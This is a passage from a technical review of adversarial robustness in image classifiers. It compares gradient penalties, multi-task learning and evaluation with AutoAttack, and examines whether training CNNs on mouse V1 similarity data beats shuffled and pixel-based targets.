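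For years the penalty had a poor reputation on large datasets, although *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reported robust networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, after 33 hours of training on four consumer graphics cards. It described the method as competitive with adversarial training. The clearest figures come from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which tested ImageNet networks against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, with an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

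| Network | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 |
| Swin transformer | Adversarial | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| Swin transformer | Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 51.6 |
| Swin transformer | Edge alignment | 76.8 | 35.0 |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Adversarial | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-50 with GeLU | Gradient penalty | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Adversarial | 59.5 | 31.6 |
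| ResNet-50 with ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9 | 6.8 |

The penalized transformer reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without training on any attacked images, but its clean accuracy fell by 6.4 points. Raising the penalty weight increased accuracy under attack by another 0.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 more.

The last row shows how easily a generic baseline can fail for technical reasons. ReLU, the usual activation function in convolutional networks, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero. Lowering a gradient penalty requires taking the gradient of a gradient, which misses these jumps. The same penalty works well on the same network with GeLU, a smooth curve of similar shape. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used ReLU networks and found that the penalty matched adversarial training, but they tested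 it on smaller images and against a weaker attack. If a co-training study tries a gradient penalty once on a ReLU network and finds no benefit, the baseline may be badly built.

Edge alignment is particularly relevant to V1 recordings because simple cells in V1 respond to edges. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to make the gradient of a label's score, viewed as an image, resemble a map of the edges in the photograph. Accuracy under attack rose from 0 to 35%, even though the loss controls only where the gradient is large, not its overall size. V1 data might make a classifier robust by a similar route. If so, the recordings would supply edge information that a few fixed filters can compute from the pixels at less expense.

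Noise injection refers to several methods, of which adding random noise to the training images is the best understood. If each pixel receives independent noise of variance s² and the loss is a squared error, the average loss rises by roughly s² times the squared L2 norm of the output's gradient. Training with noise therefore acts as a gradient penalty, a result that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues credit to Bishop (1995). They did not include noise-trained networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison, so we can't use it to compare the gain from noise with the gains from other methods.

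Bishop's argument does not cover random targets, because they do not change the pixels. Under response prediction, the random part of the target only makes the training steps more erratic, which may also improve robustness.

A third kind of noise operates inside the network when it classifies an image. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the apparent robustness of such networks often comes from unreliable gradients, in which case a stronger or better-adapted attack still succeeds. Co-trained networks avoid this problem if they contain no randomness after training.

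Label smoothing changes the targets of the classification loss. With ten labels and a smoothing of 0.1, the network is trained to give the correct label a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, instead of 1 and 0. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) attributes the robustness benefit to smaller differences between the labels' gradients, and limits the claim to gradient-based attacks. That limit matters because smoothing also narrows the gaps between the logits. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that smoothed networks withstood most gradient-based attacks better than most accepted defenses did, but that this robustness was not stable. According to *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), earlier work by Pang and colleagues found that moderate smoothing improves robustness but excessive smoothing reduces it. A change to the training loss that contains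 no information about vision can therefore produce high robustness scores if the attack used to test the network is poorly chosen.

### Whether a second task protects the first

Neural co-training resembles multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks with shared filters. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, gave a mathematical reason why more tasks should mean more robustness. Suppose that the total loss is the average of M task losses, and that their input gradients r₁, …, r_M have mean zero and the same expected squared size σ². The squared L2 norm of the average gradient is

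E‖(r₁ + … + r_M) / M‖² = (1/M²) × (sum of E‖rᵢ‖² + sum of the cross terms)

If the gradients are uncorrelated, the cross terms vanish, leaving Mσ²/M² = σ²/M. The norm is therefore σ/√M, so four tasks halve it. If every pair of gradients has a correlation of ρ, the norm is σ√((1 + (M − 1)ρ)/M). With four tasks and a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 0.79σ, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 0.71σ.

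The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to raise the average loss over all tasks. Someone attacking a co-trained classifier wants a wrong label, whether or not the network still predicts the neurons correctly. With two tasks and two pixels, for example, the gradients could be (1, 0) for classification and (0, 1) for the brain loss. The average gradient is then (0.5, 0.5), whose L2 norm is 0.71, but the classification gradient still has a norm of 1. Counting each of the 458 neurons of Safarani and colleagues as a task would in theory shrink the average gradient about 21-fold, but the attack on the label would be just as effective. A second task can protect the first only by changing the shared filters during training, and the averaging argument does not show that it will.

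In a separate test, Mao and colleagues attacked a single task. They used Taskonomy, a dataset of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, and trained 110 networks, one for each pairing of a main task with a different auxiliary task from a set of eleven. Under a 50-step L-infinity attack with a budget of 4/255, the auxiliary task improved the main task's performance in 90 of the 110 cases, by 10% on average.

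Segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, is the closest of these tasks to image classification. Its score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, from 0 to 100. The attack lowered the single-task network's score from 43.2 to 13.4. Adding an auxiliary task raised the attacked score in all ten cases, to an average of 15.3. This gain is small, about 6% of the points lost to the attack. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, an auxiliary task that only reproduced the input image, and so needed no labels or recordings, raised the segmentation score under a 100-step attack from 10.2 to 11.2.

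These gains are probably somewhat overstated. For each pair of tasks, Mao and colleagues tried auxiliary weights of 0.1 and 0.01 and kept the one with the better robust performance. The single-task network had no auxiliary weight to tune, and their tables don't show the spread across seeds.

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the work on the same dataset with 935 combinations of tasks. They confirmed the benefit for L2 attacks but found no reliable gain under L-infinity attacks or for attack budgets above 4/255. Among the larger networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts when the attack targeted one task. They argue that the vulnerability of the tasks matters more than their number, so adding a fragile task can make a network less robust.

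The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Mao and colleagues gave the auxiliary task a small weight and attacked at 4/255, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues weighted the tasks equally and usually attacked at 8/255. A lightly weighted second task may well give some protection against weak attacks. Ghamizi and colleagues found that every main task they compared had at least one auxiliary task that reduced its vulnerability, but choosing the best of four after seeing the results makes some success likely.

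In experiments by Ghamizi and colleagues, weighting the tasks unequally improved robustness to a weaker attack but not to Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. They measured the relative increase in error under attack, so lower values are better. Under the weaker attack, the increase was 0.82 for segmentation alone, 0.86 to 0.97 with equally weighted auxiliary tasks, and 0.52 to 0.58 with weights chosen for good clean performance. Under Auto-PGD, it was 0.89 for segmentation alone and 0.88 to 0.93 with the chosen weights.

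Later work has not settled the matter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that sharing more of the network between tasks can make it more vulnerable, because a perturbation that fools one task then transfers more easily to the others. *GAT* (2023) combined auxiliary tasks with adversarial training and reached 56.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, ahead of eight other adversarial training methods. Unlike in co-training, its network also learned from attacked images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the benefits of multi-task learning as fairly well explored and instead detects attacks by checking whether two vision models agree about the same image. No one seems to have directly replicated the experiments behind the original dispute in 2025 or 2026.

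### Gradient masking and the strength of the attack

An attack can fail because the network is robust or because the gradients guiding the attack are unreliable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine published defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. They distinguish gradients that are missing or incorrect, gradients that change randomly between runs, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations.

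Overconfidence can also make the gradient too small for an attack to use. If the correct label's logit exceeds that of the only plausible alternative by 20, the alternative has a probability of about two in a billion. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, and rounding can reduce it to zero, which leaves the attacker with no direction to follow. The standard ResNet-50 in the study by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues probably shows this effect. A ten-step attack failed on 0.25% of images. The average gradient norm was 0.03 on those images and 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%.

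Single-step attacks are the most likely to overstate robustness. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient once, at the original image, and changes every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. This is the best perturbation if the loss is linear over that distance. If the loss curves, the slope at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss at distance ε, and an attack that recomputes the gradient after each small step will find errors that the single step missed. *Guidance Through Surrogate* reports inflated robustness scores for a network deliberately trained to mask its gradients. The training used single-step attacks, large random starting perturbations and label smoothing.

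Black-box attacks can expose masking, but their failure is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that uses perturbations made for another network may fail because the two networks differ, and one that searches by trial and error may run out of attempts. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats black-box attacks succeeding where white-box attacks fail as a strong sign of masking. Researchers often check for this along with four other warning signs, including single-step attacks that outperform iterative ones. Popovic and colleagues caution that a defense can pass all five checks even when its robustness comes from obfuscated gradients.

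A more reliable evaluation uses several strong attacks that fail for different reasons. AutoAttack, which *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced, combines four:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD on a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all the logits shrink or grow together
- FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation
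- Square Attack, a black-box search

An image counts as correctly classified only if the network labels it correctly under all four attacks. Suppose two attacks each fool a network on 50 of 100 images, and 20 of those images are the same. Robust accuracy is 50% against each attack alone, but together they fool the network on 80 images, so the combined robust accuracy is 20%. The attack settings are also fixed in advance, so researchers can't tune an attack less carefully against their own network than against the baseline.

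AutoAttack gives only an upper limit on robustness, since another attack may find errors that its four attacks missed. RobustBench, a public ranking of more than 120 defenses, therefore lists the best known attack result beside the AutoAttack one, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes. For an unusual defense, researchers also write an adaptive attack, designed around how that defense works. Ghamizi and colleagues wrote one that rebalances the tasks at every step, so that no single task dominates the perturbation. A co-trained classifier has less need for an adaptive attack, because the brain loss is used only during training and the trained network is an ordinary one. The 2019 co-training experiments predate AutoAttack, but anyone who still has the trained networks could run it on them.

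### The gain to expect from a generic baseline

Based on the evidence, adding an arbitrary second task with a small weight might improve performance under a weak L-infinity attack by around 10%, but under a stronger attack it might have no effect or reduce performance. A gain of a few points at a small ε in a brain-trained network is therefore within the range that unrelated vision tasks can produce.

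A regularizer designed for robustness is a much harder baseline to match. In both networks with smooth activation functions, the gradient penalty reached about 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. If adversarial training on a study's own images gives 40% accuracy under attack, a well-tuned penalty should give close to 37%. A brain loss that reaches 15% on the same test would be of little use as a defense, though it could still carry information about vision that a shuffled target lacks. Comparing a brain loss with the penalty tests its practical value, while comparing it with shuffled and synthetic targets tests where the gain comes from. A study that makes claims about both needs both kinds of baseline.

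Figures from ImageNet do not transfer directly to the small images and networks used in many co-training experiments, especially because image size affects vulnerability. Each study therefore needs its own penalized network, tuned and matched for clean accuracy like any other control. The penalty made each training step for the transformer take about two and a half times as long.

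## Does mouse V1 data beat shuffled and artificial targets?

In 2019, Li and colleagues trained the same classifier with four different targets: similarities from a predictive model of mouse V1, similarities from the raw recordings, a shuffled version of the neural similarity matrix, and similarities from one layer of VGG19. The predictive model of V1 produced the network most robust to both random noise and adversarial perturbations. But training with the shuffled matrix produced about half of the gain in adversarial robustness.

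### From recordings to a similarity matrix

During each scan, a mouse with its head held still viewed 5,100 grayscale photographs from ImageNet, which Li and colleagues had reduced to 64 by 36 pixels. The mouse could run on a treadmill while it watched. It saw 5,000 of the photographs once and the other 100 ten times, for half a second each time, which makes 6,000 presentations, or 50 minutes of viewing. Li and colleagues call the repeated photographs oracle images because a neuron's average response over ten viewings is a good guide to its next response. The final target combines eight scans of about 8,000 units each. The printed scan labels begin with three different numbers, which suggests that the scans came from three mice.

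The oracle images also show how reliable each neuron is. The weight of a neuron is

w = σ / η

where σ is the standard deviation of its average response from one image to another, and η measures how much its response to the same image scatters between repeats. A neuron with σ = 2 and η = 1 has a weight of 2, while one with σ = 2 and η = 4 has a weight of 0.5. Each response is multiplied by its neuron's weight before two images are compared, so the weight enters the similarity twice, and the first neuron counts 16 times as much as the second.

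To check that the similarities belong to mouse V1 and not to one sample of cells, Li and colleagues compared them across scans. The similarities varied much less between scans than between repeats of the same image. But averaging alone would make the scans look more stable, because each scan's value is an average over many pairs of trials, whereas each value for repeats comes from a single pair. The clusters of similar images appear in all eight matrices, which is better evidence that the similarities don't depend on one sample of cells.

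For the oracle images, similarities computed from single trials correlated at only 0.39 with those from the averaged recordings. Li and colleagues therefore fitted a predictive model to each scan, a three-layer convolutional network that receives the photograph and the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed. Similarities between the model's predicted responses correlated at 0.73 with those from the averaged recordings. A second weight, the correlation between a neuron's predicted and recorded activity, scales each predicted response, so poorly predicted neurons contribute little.

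The target excludes the oracle images and consists of the predicted similarities among the other 5,000 photographs, averaged over the eight scans. These similarities form a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix with about 12.5 million different pairs.

### Matching the matrix with one early layer

The classifier was a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, trained to sort grayscale CIFAR-10 images into ten categories. Li and colleagues computed the similarity of each pair of photographs in layers 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17, and took a weighted average of the five values. They compared this average with the neural similarity by applying arctanh to both and squaring the difference. The layer weights were positive, added up to 1 and all started at 0.2. They changed during training, so Li and colleagues did not have to decide in advance which layers should resemble V1.

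In practice, one layer ends up with nearly all the weight. Once a layer matches the target slightly better than the others, training gives it more weight, and the brain loss then acts on it more strongly and improves the match further. The winner depended on the random seed, but it was always an early layer:

| Regularization weight α | Layer 1 | Layer 5 | Layer 9 | Layers 13 and 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
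| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

These weights are averages over two or three training runs, so 0.67 means that layer 5 was selected in two runs out of three. When layer 5 is selected, the brain loss changes only the filters in the first five layers, and the remaining twelve convolutional layers learn only from the classification loss. Li and colleagues report the weights only for the neural target. Training with a shuffled target might select a different layer, and the control would then regularize a different part of the network.

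### Noise and adversarial perturbations

At the highest level of Gaussian noise tested, the ordinary network classified about 20% of images correctly and the network trained on predicted V1 similarities about 50% (chance is 10%). The V1-trained network was slightly less accurate on clean images. The shuffled and VGG19 targets also helped against noise, but less than the neural target. Li and colleagues plot the controls' accuracy but don't give numbers, so the share of the noise gain that the controls reproduced is known only to lie between 0 and 1. Ordinary, shuffled and neural training ranked in the same order with a larger network, ResNet34, on the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100.

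To measure adversarial robustness, Li and colleagues searched for the smallest successful perturbation of each of 1,000 test images and reported the median size. For L-infinity, they used projected gradient descent with 35 combinations of step size and number of steps, and kept the best combination for each network. For L2, they started from an image with a different label, moved along a line to the point where the network's decision changed, and used the gradient there to find a nearer point on the boundary between the two labels. Both are white-box attacks that take many steps.

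| Target | Median L-infinity size | Median L2 size | Reproduced share, L-infinity | Reproduced share, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 | 56% | 50% |
| VGG19 similarities | 0.0028 | 0.11 | 33% | 50% |
| Predicted V1 similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 | 100% | 100% |

For the shuffled control under L-infinity, the share is (0.0030 − 0.0025) / (0.0034 − 0.0025), or 56%. Under L2, it is (0.11 − 0.09) / (0.13 − 0.09), or 50%.

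The L2 share is much less certain than it looks, because the medians have only two decimal places. A printed 0.11 can stand for anything from 0.105 to 0.115. The share is lowest if the true values are 0.095 for the ordinary network, 0.105 for the shuffled one and 0.135 for the neural one:

(0.105 − 0.095) / (0.135 − 0.095) = 0.25

It is highest if they are 0.085, 0.115 and 0.125:

(0.115 − 0.085) / (0.125 − 0.085) = 0.75

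Rounding alone therefore means the L2 share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The L-infinity figures have four decimal places, so the L-infinity share has a narrower range, from 44% to 67%, if the shuffled median is 0.0030. Li and colleagues print it as 0.003, most likely because they dropped the final zero. If they instead rounded it to three places, the share could be anywhere from zero to more than 100% of the gain.

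Li and colleagues' introduction calls the random and VGG19 targets "substantially less helpful" than the neural one, which is fair if half the gain counts as substantially less. The typical perturbation needed to fool the network trained with mouse V1 data was only 13% larger than for the shuffled network by the L-infinity measure, and about 18% larger by L2. Replacing the shuffled target with mouse V1 data improved robustness about as much as adding the shuffled target to a network with no second loss.

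VGG19 similarities did no better than shuffled ones, even though a network can learn them. This makes it less likely that the neural target did better merely because it is learnable. But VGG19 is itself easy to fool, and its similarities may have a different spread from the neural ones, in which case the same regularization weight would be a stronger or weaker constraint.

### The unspecified shuffle and the fixed weight

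Li and colleagues do not specify whether they shuffled the similarity matrix by moving individual entries or by relabelling the images. The difference matters because a network could hardly memorize individually shuffled entries in the amount of training they used. Over 40 epochs, the classifier processed about two million CIFAR-10 images and about two million photographs from the mouse experiment. Those photographs make one million pairs, about 8% of the 12.5 million available, so most of the pairs used would appear only once.

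Relabelling would make memorizing easier, because each photograph would appear about 400 times with the same wrong relations to the others. If the shuffle moved entries, 56% is roughly the effect of making the features of different images unrelated. If it relabelled images, memorizing could have reduced the measured effect, so the actual effect could be larger than 56%.

The other unknown is whether the regularization weight suited the controls. The main experiments used α = 20, and Li and colleagues mention no separate tuning for the controls. With the neural target, a weight of 2 left accuracy on noisy images almost the same as without regularization. If the shuffled target also needs a high weight to have much effect, its share of the improvement depends heavily on whether 20 was high enough. A higher weight might have helped the control, but it might have helped the neural target too.

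Researchers could answer these questions without new recordings, because Li and colleagues prepared a software image with all their code and trained networks. In the paper's public NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer specifically praised the "randomized matrix control", and none of the three asked how it worked. Another reviewer worried about the influence of the predictive model.

### Why the raw recordings helped less

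Similarities computed directly from the recordings improved accuracy on noisy images, but much less than those from the predictive model. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the variability of neural responses, and conclude that co-training needs a good predictive model to remove noise from the neural data. They did not test networks trained with the raw similarities against adversarial perturbations.

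Noise certainly distorts the similarities. Suppose that the response to each image is a signal s plus noise n, and that the noise on different images is unrelated. The noise makes both lists of responses longer without making them more alike, so the cosine shrinks:

measured similarity ≈ true similarity × ‖s‖² / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²)

If the noise is twice as large as the signal, the factor is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, and a true similarity of 0.8 appears as about 0.16. Most pairs end up near zero. A shuffled target also pushes them toward zero, so the raw target may have acted partly like a shuffled one.

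The mouse's movements also add errors. If running raises the activity of many neurons at once, two unrelated photographs shown during a run will seem similar. The predictive model takes running speed as an input, so it can separate this effect from the effect of the image.

But noise does not fully explain why the raw target failed. Under a squared-error loss, random errors in the target tend to cancel over many pairs, and the network should learn a shrunken version of the true similarities. Shrinking the network's own similarities by the same factor before comparing them with the target would largely correct for this. If the raw target still failed after that correction, the predictive model would have to be doing more than removing noise. Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

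The predictive model itself could contribute to robustness because it is a small convolutional network. Its features are built like those in the classifier's early layers, which may make its similarities easier to match. Li and colleagues also regularized it heavily, so it favors simple visual features. Neurons that it predicts badly get little weight, so the target favors the part of V1 that a three-layer network can imitate. Robustness might come from this selection, even if the original responses were no better than those of an artificial system.

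The model's similarities cover a wider range than the recorded similarities, which Li and colleagues averaged over single trials. Noise had already shrunk the similarities in each trial, so a model that only removes noise should also produce a wider range. The wider range is therefore not evidence that the model exaggerated the structure in the data, so it does not support this explanation.

Both explanations are plausible, and comparing raw with predicted similarities cannot separate them, because the noise, the influence of movement and the selection of features all change at once. Two further experiments could help distinguish them. The first would use the averaged recordings of the 100 oracle images as the target, which removes much of the noise without a predictive model. A hundred images may be enough, since Attias and colleagues obtained gains with that number, although their targets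 came from pixels. The second would fit the same predictive model to noisy responses from an untrained network. If the resulting similarities made a classifier as robust as the mouse similarities did, the gain would not come from the mouse data.

### Further attacks and a partial replication

After submitting the paper, Li and colleagues tested newer versions of the ordinary, shuffled-data and neural-data networks with more attacks. They added two measures of perturbation size, the L1 norm and L0 (the number of pixels changed). According to the figure caption, training with neural data improved robustness for L0, L1 and L-infinity, but according to the text, the improvement was in L1, L2 and L-infinity, and L0 attacks worked equally well on all the networks.

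The difference between the text and the caption matters because the text uses the L0 result as evidence against gradient masking. The reasoning is that if uninformative gradients were protecting the neural network, L0 attacks should also have been less effective against it. If the caption is right, that argument fails, and the L2 gain in the main results did not reappear in the newer networks. The caption is more likely to be wrong, since the text's argument depends on its version of the result.

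By either account, the networks remained easy to fool. The median perturbation had an L-infinity size of 0.0034, less than one of the 255 steps between black and white. Li and colleagues cite a value about 8.5 times as large, 0.029, for a network that Madry and colleagues trained on adversarial images. Neural training covered only about 3% of the distance from the ordinary network to that one. Li and colleagues defend neural training by pointing out that adversarial training takes more computation and protects poorly against perturbations measured in other ways, whereas neural training does not aim at any one measure. Their evidence for the poor protection comes from work on handwritten digits.

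A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information* (Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues, 2023), found a larger gain. It used targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. Half of these attacks succeeded at an L-infinity size of 1.25/255 on the ordinary network and 2.89/255 on the mouse-trained one, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.4 in 2019. Targeted attacks generally need larger perturbations, but that does not explain why the ratio grew. The mouse-trained network also did better on common corruptions. The main experiments include no shuffled network, so they cannot show whether the mouse data also accounts for a larger share of the gain.

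In the follow-up, the smallest successful perturbation varied between images with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With a similar spread and 1,000 images, each 2019 median would have a standard error of roughly 0.02/255, while the gap between the neural and shuffled networks was 0.10/255. The choice of test images is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Variation between training runs might explain it, but Li and colleagues give no separate figure for that variation alongside the medians.

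Attias and colleagues later retrained the predictive models with the original code and recordings, using six scans, and trained seven classifiers on the resulting similarities. The neural target again made the networks more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, a black-box attack. It did not help against SimBA, another black-box attack, which makes one small change at a time and keeps those that lower the network's confidence in the correct label. Another group has therefore reproduced the gain from mouse data, but not for every attack or with new animals. Attias and colleagues did not repeat the shuffled control, and no one appears to have done so with mouse data in 2025 or 2026, so the estimate that shuffling recovers about half the gain comes only from the 2019 experiment.

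## Can similarities computed from pixels replace mouse recordings?

Similarities computed from pixels can mostly replace mouse recordings against the attacks tried so far. Attias and colleagues repeated the 2019 mouse experiment with a target computed from the photographs. After they exaggerated the contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs, their classifiers handled random noise and two black-box attacks about as well as classifiers trained on mouse V1 data. They posted the work in October 2024 as *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness* and later retitled it *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*. However, they did not use white-box attacks, which supplied much of the evidence for mouse data in 2019, so the comparison has a large gap.

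### How a pixel similarity becomes a target

Attias and colleagues compare two photographs by turning each into a list of brightness values, subtracting the mean, and taking the cosine between the lists. These pixel similarities correlate at 0.83 with those from the predictive model of mouse V1, so a linear function of pixel similarity accounts for about 69% (0.83²) of the variance in predicted V1 similarity.

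The correlation of 0.83 is between the pixel similarities and the predictive model's similarities, and the mouse's own responses may follow the pixels less closely. In 2019, Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the model's similarities and those from averaged recordings. If both correlations held for the same pairs of images, the correlation between pixels and recordings could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.99. It would be about 0.61 (0.83 × 0.73) if the model captured everything that the pixels and the recordings have in common.

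Attias and colleagues noticed that the pixel and V1 matrices show the same pattern of similar and dissimilar images, but the pattern is stronger in V1. They therefore exaggerated the pixel similarities, setting the target to 1 if the pixel similarity was above a threshold, −1 if it was below the negative of that threshold, and 0 otherwise. Their main experiments used a threshold of 0.8 and a regularization weight of 10.

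The table applies the rule to three invented pairs. Its last column gives the penalty for a network whose similarities equal the pixel similarities. Such a network would have no penalty under the plain pixel target. Since arctanh is infinite at 1 and −1, the training code has to use values just inside those limits, and the example uses 0.99 and −0.99.

| Pair | Plain pixel target | Thresholded target | Penalty under the thresholded target |
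|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1 | (1.26 − 2.65)² = 1.93 |
| B | 0.60 | 0 | (0.69 − 0)² = 0.48 |
| C | −0.82 | −1 | (−1.16 + 2.65)² = 2.22 |

The network has to represent the images in pair A as identical, those in pair B as unrelated, and those in pair C as opposite. Because the cutoff is sharp, a pair with a similarity of 0.79 gets a target of 0 and a pair with a similarity of 0.81 gets a target of 1.

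Attias and colleagues describe the rule as treating two nearby images as adversarial versions of each other. The analogy is loose because nearby images can differ by much more than an attack changes an image. If the pixels of a 32 by 32 image have a standard deviation of 0.25, the image has an L2 size of 8 after mean subtraction. Two such images with a similarity of 0.8 are 8 × √(2 − 1.6), or about 5.1, apart. The perturbations that fooled the mouse-trained network in 2019 had a median L2 size of 0.13, about 39 times smaller. Whether a network trained to ignore the larger differences also ignores an attack depends on what kind of difference it has learned to ignore.

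### Plain and thresholded pixels give different results

The main experiments used the same type of classifier and the same image collections as in 2019. Plain pixel similarities made the classifier a little more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, but not to transferred FGSM, in which the attacker computes a single-step perturbation on an ordinary network and applies it to the regularized one. They improved robustness to uniform and salt-and-pepper noise only at high noise levels.

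The network trained with the thresholded target matched the mouse-trained one on Gaussian noise, transferred FGSM and the Boundary Attack. Attias and colleagues plot these results but don't report the numbers, so we can say only that the reproduced share is close to 1 on all three tests.

Similarities computed from plain pixels correlate at 0.83 with the mouse similarities, but training on them gives much less of the benefit. The correlation between two targets is therefore a poor guide to whether one can replace the other. The stronger contrast in the V1 similarities seems to matter more.

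Another possibility is that much of the benefit comes from the zeros. Two random photographs will rarely have a pixel similarity above 0.8, so most of the targets are probably 0. A network trained on them learns to represent most images as unrelated. That is also the general solution for a shuffled similarity matrix, which produced about half of the white-box gain in 2019. Attias and colleagues trained some networks on only the zeros and others on only the 1s and −1s, but they show the results as curves without stating how much each part contributes. Shuffling the thresholded matrix would be a more direct check. If the shuffled version did equally well, the specific pixel similarities would matter no more than the neural recordings.

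The method needs few images. Robustness improved with 1,000 regularization photographs, and even with 100. A hundred images form 4,950 pairs, and at 16 pairs per training step over 40 epochs, each pair appears about 100 times. With 5,000 images, training uses only about 4% of the 12.5 million possible pairs. Since robustness improves in both cases, the gain can't depend much on the detailed geometry of a large set of images.

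Robustness also improved when Attias and colleagues computed the pixel target from CIFAR-10, the classifier's own training set. Exposure to additional photographs therefore can't be the only explanation for the gain, at least for the pixel method. Color images gave similar results.

### Black-box tests and a tuned threshold

All of these tests used black-box attacks, which Attias and colleagues chose because a real attacker often cannot see a network's weights. That is a fair reason for studying practical security, but the choice seriously limits the tests as a comparison of two training targets.

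Transferred FGSM is weak evidence here. Its perturbations were made for a different network and may fail for that reason alone, so two regularized networks could score equally well on it but differ considerably in white-box robustness.

The Boundary Attack starts from a large perturbation and gradually shrinks it, so the result depends on how long the attack runs. Attias and colleagues ran it for 50 steps to compare robustness but for 10,000 to analyze the perturbations. After 50 steps, the perturbation may still be far larger than necessary, so the score partly measures how quickly the attack shrinks it. Two networks that score the same after 50 steps may score differently after 10,000.

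The code is public, and training one network took 34 minutes on a single graphics processor. Comparing thresholded and mouse-trained networks under AutoAttack would therefore take little compute, but no one appears to have published such a comparison in 2025 or 2026.

The tuning also favors the pixel target. Attias and colleagues state in a conference abstract, *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization* (2024), that they tuned the threshold and the weight for each combination of datasets. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a threshold of 0.2 and a weight of 4. The mouse target has no threshold, and they trained it at a weight of 10 in the comparison with plain pixels. In 2019, Li and colleagues used a weight of 20 and found that robustness to noise kept rising with the weight. If both groups average the loss over pairs in the same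 way, 10 was probably below the best weight for the mouse target.

Attias and colleagues partly answer this objection. They tested many combinations of threshold and weight, and found that settings which helped against one attack generally helped against the others. A user can therefore choose a setting by testing on Gaussian noise alone, which makes it less likely that the tuning merely fitted one attack. However, the mouse target was still tuned less than the pixel-based one.

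Even if the two targets performed equally well under fair conditions, they might work in different ways. One check is to train a network on both at once. The second target should add little if both protect the classifier through the same mechanism, and more if the mechanisms differ. Another check is to compute white-box perturbations for the mouse-trained network and apply them to the pixel-trained one. If both networks rely on the same features, these perturbations should transfer better to the pixel-trained network than to an ordinary one.

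### The part of V1 similarity that pixels do not predict

A more direct test would be to train a classifier only on the part of the V1 similarities that pixel similarities do not explain. For example, two pairs of photographs might each have a pixel similarity of 0.5 but V1 similarities of 0.45 and 0.15. If the average V1 similarity for pairs with that pixel similarity is 0.30, the unexplained parts are +0.15 and −0.15. A network trained on these values has to represent the first pair as more alike than the second, even though their pixel similarities are equal.

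Subtracting a straight-line prediction would not remove everything that can be computed from the pixels. If V1 similarity were exactly the cube of pixel similarity, and pixel similarities were spread evenly between −1 and 1, the correlation between the two would be about 0.92 and a straight line would explain 84% of the variance. The other 16% could be mistaken for a contribution from the cortex, even though it too can be computed from the pixels. Real V1 similarities also exaggerate the pixel pattern, so some of the unexplained 31% can probably be computed from the pixels as well. Averaging V1 similarity within narrow ranges of pixel similarity, as in the example with the two pairs, removes any such curved relationship.

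Some of the unexplained part will be error in the predictive model. Researchers could estimate how much by computing the unexplained part separately from two groups of mice. Only what the two groups share can reflect something that mouse V1 generally does.

The standard deviation of the unexplained part is also only 56% (√0.31) of the full similarity's, so the same regularization weight would constrain the network less. The experiment therefore needs a range of weights and a shuffled version of the unexplained part as its control. Subtracting one similarity matrix from another can also leave negative eigenvalues, and then no set of features can match the result. The experiment could avoid this by removing from each neuron's predicted response whatever a weighted sum of pixels can predict, then computing similarities from what is left.

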